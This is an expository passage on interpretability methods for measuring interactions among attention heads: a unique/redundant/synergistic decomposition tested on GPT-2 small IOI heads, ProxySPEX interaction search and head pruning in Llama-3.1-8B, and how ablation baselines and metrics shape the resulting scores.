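Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed number per pair cannot properly represent an interaction. Their example has three random binary inputs and an output of 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If a coin toss replaces any input, the expected output is 1/2 whatever the others are. One or two inputs therefore give no information about the output, even though all three together determine it.

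They prove that some pair indices give zero here, which misses the cooperation, while others give ±1/4, which makes a three-way effect look like a set of two-way effects. They put the Shapley-Taylor index in the first group, but it belongs there only at order 3 or higher. At order 2, the formula above gives ±1/6.

The proof seems to be a stronger argument against stopping at pairs than against using signed numbers, since an order-3 index would report the three-way effect in full. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers this kind of example and is not a general impossibility theorem. A more ordinary reason to want several numbers is that two heads can overlap in one context and cooperate in another, so an average across contexts can be near zero.

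Their method looks at the range of a component's effects instead of the average. Let $C$ be the set of components that are working, and let $g_i(C)$ be the gain in performance from restoring component $i$ as well. Write $\pi_i$ for the gain when $i$ is restored alone. The three parts are

$$U_i = \min_C g_i(C), \qquad R_i = \pi_i - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C g_i(C) - \pi_i$$

The unique part $U$ is the least the component adds in any context. The redundant part $R$ is how much other components can reduce what it adds alone, and the synergistic part $S$ is how much they can increase it.

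| Structure | Shapley value of A | Shapley-Taylor scores of A, B and the pair (noising) | $U$, $R$ and $S$ of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 1/2 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| two components that each write 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 |

The three parts sum to the component's largest gain, not to a share of the joint effect. In an AND gate, for example, each input has a synergy of 1, so the synergies sum to 2 even though the gate's whole output is 1. The method therefore describes interactions without dividing them among components.

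### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues tested the method on ten heads in GPT-2 small, chosen to cover five functional groups. With ten heads they could run all 1,024 subsets, which took about 21 minutes on one CPU for five samples of 30 prompts. They replaced each removed head's output with its average on prompts with unrelated names, and left the other 134 heads intact. The gains below are in logit difference.

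| Head | Group | Gain alone | $U$ | $R$ | $S$ | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.191 |
| L10H0 | name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | 0.783 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | 1.815 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 | 1.508 |
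| L4H11 | previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 | 0.441 |

Restoring L9H9 or L4H11 alone has almost no effect, but restoring either with certain other components can add about half a unit of logit difference. Aghilar and colleagues describe both heads, along with L10H0, as nearly invisible to first-order patching. L10H0 doesn't fit that description well, because restoring it alone lowers the logit difference by 0.235, about as much as the weakest S-inhibition head raises it, so a first-order method would detect it and score it as harmful.

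"First-order patching" here also has the unusual meaning of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. Ordinary noising starts from an intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored heads that way, though with a different form of ablation, and all three heads ranked in the top twelve of 144.

For pairs, the method takes the largest positive and the largest negative interaction over all contexts. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy, which fits a chain where one head passes on the other's signal. The pair made up of the duplicate-token head and the induction head scored 0 for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy, as expected of two routes to the same signal.

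Other parts of the account fit the numbers less well. Aghilar and colleagues say that heads in the same group are mainly redundant, but among the ten heads, both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads score higher for synergy than for redundancy. They also give +0.193 as the strongest net synergy of any pair, which can't be right if the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads average 0.38. The signs of the interactions are probably more reliable than their sizes.

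They then extended the analysis to 26 heads, including the two negative name movers. Restoring L10H7 alone raises the logit difference by 1.05, but the effect ranges from −2.02 to +1.78 depending on which other heads are working, so no single score could describe this head.

Even the new labels can mislead. The method labels pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head as strongly redundant, with redundancy exceeding synergy by 0.877 on average. It does so because each head makes the other less useful, but the heads do different jobs, since the S-inhibition heads seem to steer the negative name movers.

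### Searching for the few interactions that matter

Measuring every interaction becomes impractical soon after ten heads. Searching for the large interactions is feasible if they involve few components and most other interactions are close to zero. SPEX, a method from 2025, relies on this sparsity. With 100 features, there are about 79 million possible sets of up to five, and SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model runs to find the important ones.

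Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs about tenfold by using a second regularity. Dropping one member from a strong interaction usually leaves a smaller set that also interacts strongly. On film reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the smaller sets made this way from the strongest interactions were also among the strongest. A search can therefore find large interactions by adding members to small ones.

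ProxySPEX first runs the model on random subsets. It then trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the model's output from which features are present. Trees of this kind learn stepwise interactions well. Finally, it converts the trees exactly into a sum with one coefficient for each set of features:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\, F(T)$$

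Here $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Up to a constant factor, if $T$ has one member, $F(T)$ is its Banzhaf value, and if $T$ has more, $F(T)$ is the interaction among them, averaged over all states of the other features. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. This form can handle an OR gate because each input has an average effect of 1/2, even though noising either one alone does nothing.

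Across four text and image datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the output for new subsets about 15% to 25% better (by $R^2$) than LASSO, an additive regression that sets small coefficients to zero. As Butler and colleagues added more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped.

They then treated attention heads as the features. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took three consecutive layers at a time, or 96 heads, and removed heads at random while the model answered 120 multiple-choice questions on American history. Each group of layers took 5,000 runs, or about two and a half hours on one GPU. Measuring each of the 4,560 pairs of heads once in the otherwise intact model would have taken about as long. The random runs show how heads interact when many others are missing, and include interactions among three or more heads.

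They used the fitted models to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions. Keeping the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than keeping those chosen with LASSO or the best of 5,000 random selections, in each group of layers and at every level of pruning tested. Interactions within a layer made up a larger share of the fitted model in deeper layers. For this experiment, Butler and colleagues reported accuracy after pruning, but not an $R^2$ on new subsets of heads. The results therefore support the choice of heads but don't show how accurate the individual interaction scores are.

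*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) later found that interactions were unnecessary for a simpler goal, identifying the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for mathematics problems. Its additive search covered all 1,024 heads in 300 runs. Removing the five heads it found had an effect comparable to removing the five that ProxySPEX found in 500 runs over 96 heads. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original budget, so the comparison doesn't show both methods at their best. But it makes sense that a few dominant heads would stand out in an additive fit, while the effect of pruning dozens of heads at once depends more on how they combine.

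ProxySPEX can also fail when an interaction among many features isn't accompanied by interactions among fewer of them. Butler and colleagues built artificial functions from interactions of exactly five features, and the trees did poorly on them. The three-input example from Aghilar and colleagues has the same property, since no single input or pair reveals anything. It is unknown whether attention heads form interactions like that, because the evidence for the stepwise pattern comes from words and image patches.

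### How the measurement shapes the interaction

All these scores depend on what replaces a missing component. In the three-input example with every input equal to 1, suppose missing inputs are replaced with 0 instead of a coin toss. The output is then 1 for any input alone, 0 for any two and 1 for all three. Measured from the all-zero baseline, each input has an effect of 1, each pair has an interaction of −2, and the triple has an interaction of +4. The interaction was therefore purely three-way before partly because a coin toss replaced the missing inputs.

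In tests on tabular data, Aghilar and colleagues found that switching between two reasonable replacements changed the redundant and synergistic parts by about 0.1 on average. They didn't report this check for the attention heads.

Butler and colleagues set removed heads to zero and then scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate. When half of a layer's heads are removed, the output of each remaining head doubles. Each head's contribution therefore depends on how many other heads in the layer are present, so some of the interactions within a layer may come from the rescaling. But the rescaling applies equally to every layer, so it wouldn't by itself explain why those interactions grow with depth.

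The measured interactions depend just as much on the metric. Two components whose effects add exactly in log-odds can form an AND gate in accuracy, if it takes both to push the right answer past the threshold at which the model picks it. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy, as did Butler and colleagues, so some of the interactions in their scores may come from this threshold.

Shapley values are the same whether they are computed before or after averaging over prompts, but the unique, redundant and synergistic parts can depend on the order. Suppose a head's gain is −1 alone and +1 with a partner on one prompt, and the reverse on another. The head interacts strongly with its partner on each prompt, but its average gain is zero with or without the partner, so all three parts computed from the average are zero. Aghilar and colleagues averaged the logit difference over 30 prompts before computing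 the parts, so opposite effects could have cancelled.

The shares also depend on how the researcher divides the model into components. The two inputs of an AND gate get a Shapley value of 1/2 each. If the first input is really two heads that are both necessary, and the researcher scores them separately, each of the three components gets 1/3. The first input's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the model is the same. Banzhaf values keep that total at 1/2 but lower the other input's score from 1/2 to 1/4.

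The choice of which heads to include has a similar effect, because every head outside the chosen set keeps working. Restoring L8H6 alone raised the logit difference by 0.467 when the set had ten heads, but by only 0.017 when it had 26, because far fewer of the heads it works with were still active.
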